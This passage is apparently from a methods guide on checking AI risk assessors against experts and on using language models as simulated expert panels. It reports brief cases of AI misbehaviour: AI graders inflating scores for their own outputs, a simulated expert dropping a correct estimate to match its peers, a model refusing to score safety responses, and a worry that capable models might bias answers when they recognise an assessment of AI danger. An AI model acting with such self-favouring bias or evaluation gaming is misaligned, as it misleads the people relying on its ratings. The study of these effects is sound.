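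Holding reviewers to account has mixed effects. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced automation bias. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Voters are probably much more likely to notice a crime by a released defendant than a needless detention. This kind of pressure makes people avoid one type of error without making them more accurate. Reviewers of AI products may face the opposite pressure if their managers notice every delayed launch but never hear about missed risks.

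The value of letting experts reject a rating also depends on how good their judgement is. In Allegheny County, workers could order an investigation freely but needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk cases, and they still dismissed a third of them. Under the specimen protocol, an expert likewise needs a second opinion only to lower a rating. An organisation can later relax this requirement for reviewers whose overrides have proved right. It will have to identify them by tracking how their overrides turn out, because the judges who outperformed the algorithm had about as many years of experience as those who did worse than it.

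## How many expert checks does it take to trust an AI assessor?

Reviewers overlook many of an AI assessor's errors, so an organisation needs to find out how many errors the assessor makes. System validation estimates this by comparing the assessor's ratings with experts' blind ratings of a sample of cases. The estimate has a margin of error and depends on which cases were sampled and how reliable the experts are.

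### Agreement beyond chance

Two assessors who rate most products as low-risk will agree on many of them even if neither reads the case descriptions. Cohen's kappa (κ), a common measure of agreement, subtracts what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

In their final list, Constantinides and colleagues rated 80 of the 138 uses of phones and wearables high-risk, 57 low-risk and one unacceptable. GPT-4 rated 59 high-risk, 78 low-risk and one unacceptable. If GPT-4 had assigned the same numbers of ratings at random, it would have matched the researchers on "high-risk" in 80/138 × 59/138 = 24.8% of cases and on "low-risk" in 57/138 × 78/138 = 23.3%. Chance agreement is therefore about 48.1%. Observed agreement was 84.8%, so κ = (0.848 − 0.481) / (1 − 0.481) = 0.71.

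Landis and Koch (1977) classed kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. But kappa, like raw agreement, does not show the direction of errors. If GPT-4's 21 misses had all been false alarms instead, kappa would have been slightly lower, at 0.67.

Kappa does detect an assessor whose ratings don't depend on the cases. If 95 of 100 products are low-risk, a program that rates everything low-risk agrees with the expert 95% of the time, but it misses all five dangerous products and has a kappa of 0.

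### How well would another expert do?

Whether 0.71 is a good result depends on how well experts agree with one another. If two experts each get a yes-or-no rating right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Even a perfect AI assessor would match either of them only 90% of the time, so an organisation that insisted on 95% agreement would reject it. Constantinides and colleagues don't report how often their two raters agreed before discussing the cases, so we can't compare GPT-4's 0.71 with the raters' agreement with each other.

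The alternative annotator test turns this comparison into a pass-or-fail decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the AI represents a group of experts at least as well as one of its own members does. Their procedure has five steps:

1. At least three experts rate a random sample of 50 to 100 cases, and the AI rates the same cases.
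2. Set one expert aside. For each case, count how many of the other experts gave the same rating as the AI, and how many gave the same rating as the expert set aside.
3. Work out how often the AI did at least as well as that expert, and how often the expert did at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the expert's figure, because the AI is cheaper. Then test whether the AI's figure is higher than this reduced figure by more than chance would explain.
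5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the AI matches the other experts better than expert A does in 12 cases out of 100, A matches them better in 8, and the two tie in 80. The AI does at least as well as A in 92 cases, and A does at least as well as the AI in 88. A lead of four percentage points could easily be luck, and it would take roughly 340 cases to show that a lead of that size was real. But if the test allows the AI to trail A by 10 percentage points, the AI only has to beat 78, and it passes comfortably. An AI slightly worse than A would pass too.

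That allowance is reasonable for cheap bulk labelling. For risk ratings, an organisation should probably set it close to zero, which will require a larger sample. It could also require the AI to beat more than half of the experts, since Calderon and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for high-stakes fields. It has to count misses separately because the test treats all errors alike.

The original test needs the same experts to rate every case, which few organisations can arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program draws three human ratings for each case, replaces one with the AI's rating and checks how much the panel's agreement changes. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with several raters and missing ratings. By default, the AI may increase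 disagreement by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the AI on the panel has to stay above 0.56.

In simulations, an AI that was better than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 cases and 98% of the time with 200. A worse one passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 35% of 201 pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt.

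The results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Its human raters agreed almost perfectly (0.90), but replacing one of them with the best model cut agreement to 0.61. Good results on other tasks are therefore a poor substitute for testing a model on an organisation's own cases.

### What a small sample can show

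If the AI assessor and the experts agree on 45 of 50 cases, the observed agreement rate is 90%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 79% to 96%. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples. Its last column covers the separate case where the experts find no misses.

| Cases checked | True agreement if 90% of the sample agrees (95% interval) | Miss rate still possible if the sample contains no misses |
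|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79–96% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 86–93% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 89–91% | 0.1% |

The last column is based on how likely a run of clean checks would be at a given miss rate. If 1% of cases were misses, 300 random checks would still all come out clean about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so 300 clean checks can't rule out a miss rate close to 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, known as the "rule of three".

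The rule only works if the organisation counts the right cases. It has to check low ratings to learn how many of them are wrong. The specimen protocol lets a low rating stand if the chance of error is below 0.8%, and supporting that figure would take about 375 checked low ratings with no errors. To learn what share of high-risk products the assessor catches, the organisation has to count only the high-risk ones in the sample. If 300 random products include only 30 that are high-risk, and the assessor catches all 30, it could still be missing nearly 10% of high-risk products in general. GPT-4's figure of 74% comes from 80 high-risk uses, so its 95% interval is 63% to 82%.

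All these intervals assume a random sample of cases that nobody used to tune the AI assessor. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, prepared language models for the entrance exam of a Polish tribunal that rules on public procurement. They tuned their software on five past exams, with satisfactory results. In the real exam, the models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. These models are now well out of date, but testing newer ones on familiar cases carries the same risk.

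### Checking more where a miss would be costly

A random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases. Suppose an AI assessor has rated 8,800 products as low-risk, and 800 of them involve a sensitive subject such as children or critical infrastructure. If an organisation checks 400 at random, only about 36 will be sensitive. It could instead check 200 sensitive products and 200 others.

Suppose the experts find 20 misses among the 200 sensitive products (10%) and one among the 200 others (0.5%). To estimate the total, the organisation has to apply each rate to the whole group. That gives 80 misses among the 800 sensitive products and 40 among the 8,000 others, so about 120 of the 8,800 low ratings are wrong, or 1.4%. Dividing the 21 misses by the 400 checks would give about 5%, almost four times that estimate.

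There is also a standard formula for splitting the checks so that the estimated total cost of misses is as precise as possible. Each group gets checks in proportion to

number of cases × cost of a miss × √(p × (1 − p)),

where p is a first guess at the group's miss rate. With the rates above, and a sensitive miss five times as costly as any other, about 270 of the 400 checks should go to the sensitive products. The remaining 130 are still necessary, since they are the only way to discover that an "ordinary" subject is more dangerous than anyone thought.

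### How many products are really high-risk?

Companies and regulators often want an overall figure, such as the share of products that are high-risk. They can't simply use the share the AI assessor flags, because misses lower it and false alarms raise it. If they know how often the assessor makes each error, they can correct for both.

Suppose the assessor rates 12% of 10,000 products as high-risk. Its sensitivity, which is another word for recall, is 74%, like GPT-4's. Its specificity, the share of low-risk products that it correctly rates as low-risk, is 98%. The true share is then

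(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
= (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.74 + 0.98 − 1) = 13.9%.

As a check, the assessor would catch 1,028 of the 1,389 high-risk products and also flag 2% of the other 8,611, or 172, for a total of 1,200 flagged products. Epidemiologists use the same formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

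The estimate of the true share depends on the accuracy of both error rates, and the 98% specificity is an assumption. GPT-4 raised no false alarms among 57 low-risk uses, which is consistent with a specificity anywhere from about 95% to 100%. The true share would be 10.1% at 95% specificity and 16.2% at 100%. When most products are harmless, a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. The formula also fails if the new products are harder to rate than those in the test.

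Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids borrowing error rates from an earlier test. It combines the AI's ratings of all the cases with expert ratings of a random few:

1. The AI assessor rates all 10,000 products and flags 12%.
2. Experts rate a random 500 of them blind.
3. Someone compares the two sets of ratings on those 500. Say the AI missed 18 high-risk products and raised 9 false alarms. Its count is then 9 too low, which is 1.8% of the sample.
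4. Adding this correction to the AI's overall figure gives 12% + 1.8% = 13.8%.
5. The margin of error depends mainly on how much the AI's errors vary within the sample. Here it is about 2 percentage points either way.

The experts' 500 ratings alone would have given a margin of about 3 points, and reducing it to 2 without the AI would have taken around 1,100 expert ratings. The AI helps because a random sample may contain too many risky products by chance, but the AI will flag more products in that sample too, so subtracting one set of ratings from the other cancels much of the sampling error. If the AI is poor, the correction varies so much that the experts' ratings alone would be more precise. Later versions of the method therefore give the AI's ratings less weight when they contain less information.

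Prediction-powered inference relies on the experts being correct. It corrects the total but not the individual ratings, so in this example about 360 high-risk products would still have a low rating, and nobody would know which ones.

### Five recent validations

Researchers have recently compared several AI assessors with people, in very different ways. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at IBM that searches the web for evidence on whether a given risk applies to a given use of AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find the entries in an incident database that match a question, for example about injuries involving self-driving cars. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models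 to grade how 18 AI models respond to safety tests, and organises the results by the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The other two studies come from business and economics. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Visa asked five language models to explain what makes merchants more or less risky, and then to grade one another's explanations. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), Gao and Huang had four models score how serious an AI failure would be in each of 2,087 work activities.

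| Study | People | Cases they rated | Did they see the AI's answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirupathi and colleagues | 3 experts | 50 records, three questions each | Yes | Majority agreed with the system in 129 of 146 judgements (88%) |
| Mengesha and colleagues | 3 for one question, 4 for the other | A sample of incidents for each question | No | κ between AI and people 0.69 and 0.81; between people 0.56 and 0.68 |
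| Emmerson and colleagues | 2 raters | 95 responses | No | κ between AI and people 0.78 and 0.79; between people 0.82 |
| Wang and colleagues | 26 experts | 5 models' explanations | Scored independently | AI graders 0.46 points more generous on a ten-point scale |
| Gao and Huang | 31 experts | 100 activities | No | Experts rated ambiguous activities as riskier than the AI did |

The 88% for LITMUS is weaker evidence than it looks because the experts saw the system's label and the figure pools three questions. On the easiest question, whether the risk scenario fitted the described use, the majority of experts agreed with the system in 49 of 50 records. On whether the label was right, the majority agreed with the system in 42 of 49 records (86%, 95% interval 73% to 93%), and all three experts gave the same answer only 22 times.

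In a separate test, Tirupathi and colleagues checked LITMUS against 200 uses based on real incidents and 120 invented cases without the risk in question. The system missed 4 of the 200 when they worded the claim as "this is a risk", and 23 when they worded it as "this is not a risk". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 both times, because false alarms fell from 33 to 11 with the second wording. Any organisation can easily run this kind of test by asking the same question in different words, as long as it looks at the misses as well as the overall score.

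Mengesha and colleagues found that, in the combined result, the AI agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. This can happen when the AI makes fewer random errors than people do. In the earlier example, the perfect assessor matched each expert more often than the experts matched each other for this reason. But the AI did worse on whether an incident involved the right kind of harm from self-driving cars, where kappa was 0.51 between the AI and people and 0.80 between people.

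The researchers call the exercise a sanity check. One person agreed perfectly with the AI about the chatbot incidents, so the researchers suspected that this person had learned the AI's answers. They recommend at least five raters, a second run and a second model.

Emmerson and colleagues report perfect agreement (a kappa of 1.00) on loss of control between the human raters and GPT-5.6 Luna, one of their two AI graders, but that category had only five responses. A grader that agreed with people 55% of the time would match them on all five about once in 20 tries. On harmful manipulation, which had 50 responses, the two AI graders' kappas with the human raters were 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.79 between the human raters themselves.

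The other grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 responses. Ten of these were among the 15 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so its perfect kappa in that category is also based on five responses. An organisation should treat a refusal as a missing rating and send the case to an expert, because the cases a model refuses to score may be the most dangerous ones.

Visa's study had 26 experts review explanations from five models. That is enough experts for a precise average opinion of each explanation, but five explanations are a small sample for predicting how the AI graders would do on new ones. If each expert scored all five, the study collected 130 scores, which could instead have covered 43 explanations with three experts each.

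The study is more useful as a warning against letting AI replace the experts in a validation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own explanations 0.77 and 0.71 points higher than the other AI graders did. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored theirs about 0.3 points lower and came closest to the human experts. Hiding the authors' names reduced these biases by only about a quarter. Karp and colleagues also found that AI graders often disagreed with the official committee on the Polish exam.

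Gao and Huang chose their 100 activities according to how much the four models disagreed. In the 34 activities with the most disagreement, the models' average risk score was 2.51 out of 5. The 11 technology experts averaged 2.69, and the 20 experts in risk and management averaged 2.86. Gao and Huang attribute the difference to liability, arguing that people who have to answer for an accident are more cautious about ambiguous tasks.

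But in the 49 activities where the models agreed, both groups of experts gave slightly lower scores than the models (3.62 and 3.65 against 3.80). Over all 100 activities, the risk and management experts' average was only 0.07 points above the models'. The experts' averages were closer to the middle at both the high and low ends, which could also happen if some unsure experts chose middling scores. A company that raised all its AI risk scores by 0.35, the gap for ambiguous activities, would overcorrect the clear-cut ones. Gao and Huang left the AI scores unchanged, though their reason was that a later step in their model already penalises risky activities.

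### Errors that everyone shares

High agreement can also mean that the AI assessor and the experts make the same mistakes. If they all misjudge the same 10% of cases because they apply an outdated version of a rule, kappa is still 1. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of agreement more precise. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that every test based on human ratings has this limitation.

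An AI and the experts checking it are likely to make the same errors when they draw on the same sources. One of the incidents in the LITMUS test concerned Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying business after its software predicted house prices badly. LITMUS was given an anonymous description of the software, found research on highly accurate price models, and concluded that poor performance was not a risk. An expert who had read the same research might well have agreed.

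Finding such errors requires comparing ratings with something other than opinion. Wang and colleagues compared the AI's assessments of merchant risk with four years of payment data. For four of the five models, the rank correlation was between 0.56 and 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Few organisations have data like this for the risks of AI products, but most can collect complaints, incident reports and regulators' decisions. It is worth checking the original ratings of products that later caused harm, even if there are only a handful.

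### When experts disagree for good reasons

Tirupathi and colleagues point out that two equally informed experts can legitimately disagree on whether a risk applies, because the answer partly depends on which harms they choose to consider.

When two experts disagree, the organisation can start with the reasons they logged under the specimen protocol. If one expert knew something that the other didn't, it can add that information to the case description and have both rate the case again. If they read a criterion differently, it can rewrite the criterion. Any remaining disagreement probably reflects different values or professional roles. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, because a two-to-one vote produces the same "correct" label as a unanimous one.

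For these cases, keeping every rating and counting the AI assessor as wrong only if no expert gave the same rating makes more sense. The organisation should also check whether the AI agrees with one group of experts more than another. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI that followed the larger of two groups usually passed the ordinary test, even though it ignored the smaller group's view. They suggest running the test separately for each group, which might mean lawyers, engineers and representatives of the people affected. This is expensive because it takes at least three ratings per case from each group.

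They also offer a stricter version of the test, which an AI fails if it makes the panel agree much more than before. This would matter in practice, because in 49 of the 71 pairings that passed the ordinary test with the standard prompt, agreement rose when the AI replaced a person. Higher agreement is a benefit on a factual question, but on a contested one the AI may be hiding a dispute that the decision-maker ought to know about.

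If the experts hardly agree with each other, a validation is pointless however many cases it covers. Omar and colleagues found that even random ratings can pass their test when human agreement is below 0.1, and they advise using it only when agreement is at least 0.2. An organisation whose experts agree less than that should work on its criteria before testing the AI assessor.

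## How can an estimate be checked when no true answer exists?

A rating under the AI Act can be compared with a legal text, but many AI risk models also need numbers that nobody can look up or observe, such as the probability that a criminal group with access to a certain language model will succeed in writing new malware. Nobody can test this with real criminals, and one successful attack would reveal little, because it could happen whether the probability was 10% or 90%. For the worst harms, people make the estimate to prevent the events that would show whether it was right.

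Nuclear engineers and climate scientists, who have long had the same problem, use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts. It can remove some known causes of error, but it can't prove that an estimate is right.

### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes its three basic features. Experts answer questionnaires separately and anonymously. They answer in several rounds, and before each new round they see a statistical summary of the last one. The result is a statistic, such as the median, so the group doesn't have to agree. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the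 group's answers has to defend or reconsider it.

Dalkey reports that answers converged, mostly between the first and second rounds, and became more accurate where RAND could check them. Convergence is harder to interpret when nobody can check the answers. Experts may move towards the group because they have learned something or because they dislike being the outlier, and the final numbers look the same either way. A few years later, Sackman (1974) concluded in *Delphi Assessment* that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

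### The IDEA protocol

A newer version lets the experts talk to each other between rounds. It is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. At least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the draft questions for ambiguity.
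2. The organisers recruit about 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Age, experience and publications are poor guides to who will estimate well, so a mixed group is safer than one famous expert.
3. Each expert answers alone. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies within the range.
4. An analyst converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence and shows everyone the answers under code names.
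5. The experts discuss the differences with a facilitator. They try to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and don't have to reach a consensus.
6. Each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the analyst averages them.

For step 4, suppose an expert's best guess is 30%, with a range of 20% to 45%, and the expert is 60% sure of that range. To turn it into an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 30 − 10 × 80/60 = 16.7%, and the upper end becomes 30 + 15 × 80/60 = 50%.

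In one example from the guide, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The first-round average was 10.16, because one expert's figure was far higher than the others', which were all 0.5 or less. After a discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Taking the median in the first round would have removed most of the error without any discussion, but using the median also means ignoring a lone expert who happens to be right.

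In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on questions about natural resources. Pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion among the experts improved them further. When answers can't be checked, the guide to the protocol recommends testing the same experts on similar questions with known answers.

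### Fifty estimates for one type of attack

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have applied IDEA to cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), they calculate the yearly damage from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To find out how AI changes each factor, they ask questions of this form: if a certain task is the hardest an AI can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to that AI could develop this malware? The tasks come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, such as Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges.

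An earlier pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues' *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used the approach for a single factor. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about this work, some experts objected that the benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate.

The full cyber-risk study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), modelled nine types of attack. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability. That made 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons, and the experts had to repeat them all after the discussion. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Some still made mistakes. One gave a figure three times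 lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same figure for every level of capability. Covering all nine attack types required thousands of estimates, so the team used language models in the role of experts for the other eight.

### Language models as panellists

A simulated expert is a language model instructed to answer as a particular specialist, such as a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put five of them on a panel. Each receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with reasons. A language model acting as mediator then summarises the estimates and arguments without saying who gave them. The simulated experts revise their answers, and a program takes the mean or median.

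Lorenz and Fritz couldn't compare the results with a true answer, so they set four tests that a reliable estimator should do well on: calibration on stand-in questions with known answers, sensitivity to evidence, agreement with human panels, and quality of reasoning. They regard failure on either of the first two as disqualifying. Disagreement with human experts counts for less because the experts can be wrong too.

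In the calibration test, researchers hid one AI system's published success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the results of other systems. On three benchmarks, estimates by the two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the published rates at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Their estimates were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

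These correlations slightly overstate the panels' accuracy. One benchmark, BountyBench, has three types of task, and AI systems are far better at patching security flaws than at finding them. Guessing the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79. The panels' estimates had a correlation of at least 0.95 overall, but an average of only 0.71 within each type. On another benchmark, the largest error was for a system that outperformed all the systems the panel had seen. That is worrying because many risk questions concern AI more capable than any so far.

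The simulated experts also gave a plausible range with each estimate. These ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals. Doing so would understate the uncertainty in a risk model.

The panels did use the evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlations on two benchmarks were slightly negative (−0.22 and −0.40), and with all the information they rose to 0.97 and 0.92. The models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to state Cybench scores from memory, so they weren't simply remembering published scores. But descriptions of the benchmark barely helped. Most of the improvement in the correlations came from the names of the AI systems, and a hypothetical future AI has no name or reputation for a panel to use.

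To compare models with people, Lorenz and Fritz repeated three earlier studies. One of them, the malware pilot, had two human panels, whose estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of the first panel and must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the second, so how closely it agrees with human experts depends on which panel it is compared with.

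The only test outside cybersecurity used a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human panel's 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. When the researchers added observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. This shows how easily a simulated panel can be updated with new evidence, but not that the evidence is weighted correctly. The observed values were 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres, smaller than their margins of error, yet one median for 2300 fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a shift of this size is correct.

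### An ambiguous question about ransoms

The test of reasoning was most useful when it exposed a badly worded question. In the ransomware study, the question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. Taken literally, the question includes victims who pay nothing, so the starting point is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. The human experts instead estimated how much a paying victim pays, which was the intended question.

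At the lowest level of AI capability, the human median was $550,000, while the simulated panels' first-round medians were $180,000 and $175,000. Lorenz and Fritz read the reasoning and found that four of the five simulated experts on each panel had started from $165,000. They reworded the question to ask explicitly about victims who pay, then ran it again. All ten simulated experts now started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median at every level, while Opus 4.1 rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest.

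The models had arguably interpreted the original question more accurately than the people had. With only one panel, human or simulated, the problem might have gone unnoticed, and confusing the two interpretations changes the estimated ransom by a factor of more than three.

The reasons Opus 4.1 gave with its estimates would not have been enough to find the cause. They included factors such as better identification of valuable data, but the $165,000 appeared only in the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produces before answering. An organisation that uses simulated experts should therefore keep these traces wherever the provider makes them available.

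The second round also made one panel's estimates worse. A single Opus 4.1 expert had read the question as intended and estimated $575,000, but it cut this to $275,000 after seeing that its estimate was an outlier, far above the others. A GPT-5.1 expert in the same position kept its estimate and correctly suspected that the others had mixed in the probability of payment. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of the final answers is a poor measure of uncertainty, and that the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models are better.

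Reading the reasons doesn't always help. The panels differed enormously on how many attacks there would be if criminals had an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. The last row of this table multiplies the two medians above it:

| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
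| Attacks per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | about 8,400 | about 158,000 |

Both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but assumed very different limits. Lorenz and Fritz also sorted 1,862 human and simulated rationales by the kinds of argument they contained. Once they had accounted for the panel and the question, the kind of argument explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates. A sensible-sounding rationale is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

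### Where the simulated panel saw less risk

In the original cyber-risk study, the simulated experts were five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that each answered once. The simulated experts' probabilities for the ransomware attacks that the nine human experts had also assessed were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human estimates, by up to 70%.

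These gaps grow when the risk model multiplies the factors. If the simulated figures for the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each half the human figure, the simulated total would be one eighth of the human total. In some cases, the human experts' estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times the simulated panel's. Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated totals may be systematically too low, which matters most for the eight types of attack that no human panel assessed.

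Scaling all simulated estimates up would not fix this, because Opus 4.1 predicted far more attackers than the human experts did on the same type of attack. The choice of model also matters more than the choice of role. In Lorenz and Fritz's repeat of the study, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the second, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8 and 4.4. Five roles played by one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, so the smaller spread of the simulated panel's estimates isn't a reason to trust them more. The human experts' estimates of total risk also became more uncertain for more capable AI, while the simulated estimates showed no clear pattern.

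Some of the simulated estimates contradicted each other. For certain factors, the panel expected an AI that could solve a harder task to help attackers less than one that could solve only an easier task. The instructions stated that the AI could also solve all the easier tasks, so the estimates should never have fallen as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack, or that the tasks may have been ranked in the wrong order of difficulty. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give estimates that rose with task difficulty.

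For espionage by the most capable state hackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated estimates implied that the AI of 2025 made attackers less harmful than no AI at all. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder attackers, but part of the effect came from the ranges they gave. For quantities, the study calculates an average as (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6, with end points fitted to the experts' ranges. For example, a baseline of 5, 10 and 60 has an average of 17.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps a little might answer 7, 11 and 15. The best guess is higher, but the average falls to 11 because the highest value has dropped from 60 to 15.

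One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated values for plausibility. There is little evidence that such a review works. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a small test in which they falsified 3 of 12 baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them to an expert reviewer. The expert objected to all three, but a reviewer who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

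### The case for and against simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conclusions of a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed the idea. The participants pointed out that few people understand both AI and a particular risk such as cyberattacks, and that their time is expensive. Some worried about how little evidence there is for simulated experts, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether they could replace human ones. Another option is to ask superforecasters, who are generalists with very good records of prediction, though it isn't clear how well they would do on such technical questions.

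Repeatability is probably a better argument for simulated panels than cost. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The cyber-risk study, published a month later, used 55% as its "state of the art". It covered several levels of capability, so a reader can look up a higher one. But once AI systems solve nearly every task, the researchers need a harder benchmark and a new set of estimates. A human panel won't reconvene every few months, whereas a simulated one can redo the estimates in minutes, and researchers can also use it to test the effect of changing a single assumption.

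Jackson and colleagues caution that the estimates reflect whatever is in the models' training data, including gaps and biases that different models may share. The gaps are large in cybersecurity, because attackers reveal little and victims often keep quiet. They also consider it circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are, and more capable models might recognise such an exercise and give biased answers. Finally, they note that policymakers may trust human experts more even where the models do equally well.

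The evidence is also narrow. Apart from the ice-sheet study, all these tests concern cyberattacks, and none covers biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Fritz co-wrote both *Scalable Delphi* and the cyber-risk study, and Murray co-wrote the cyber-risk study and the workshop report.

The workshop's participants saw some ways to make progress without a true answer. One is to vary an uncertain estimate and see how much the total changes, since an error in a number that hardly affects the total does little harm. Another is to test parts of a risk model by experiment. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which draws on research with human participants, found that some hacking tasks that novices and fairly technical users couldn't complete with the chatbots of 2025 were now within reach of anyone who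 can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Such an experiment can check the probability that an attacker completes a step, but not how many criminals will try, which is where the panels differed most.

For now, simulated experts seem good enough for drafting a risk model, comparing safeguards, and estimating probabilities close to a known baseline. They aren't good enough to show that a total risk is below a limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their study's exact numbers.

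### What human experts still need to do

People have to frame the questions, and a simulated panel can help them test the wording. If the first-round answers cluster around two values, as they did at about $165,000 and $550,000, the simulated experts probably interpreted the question in two ways. Finding this out early takes much less effort than finding it out after nine human experts have spent weeks on their answers.

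Someone also has to check that the estimates are consistent with each other. Software can flag cases where more capable AI seems to help attackers less, or where an average falls below the baseline although the best guess has risen. It can also compare answers to the same question based on different evidence. When Murray and colleagues described the same AI systems by their results on two different benchmarks, the simulated estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. An expert then has to decide whether an anomaly is a mistake or a real effect, because AI tools may well hinder some attackers. Estimates that pass these checks can still be wrong, because a panel can make the same error throughout.

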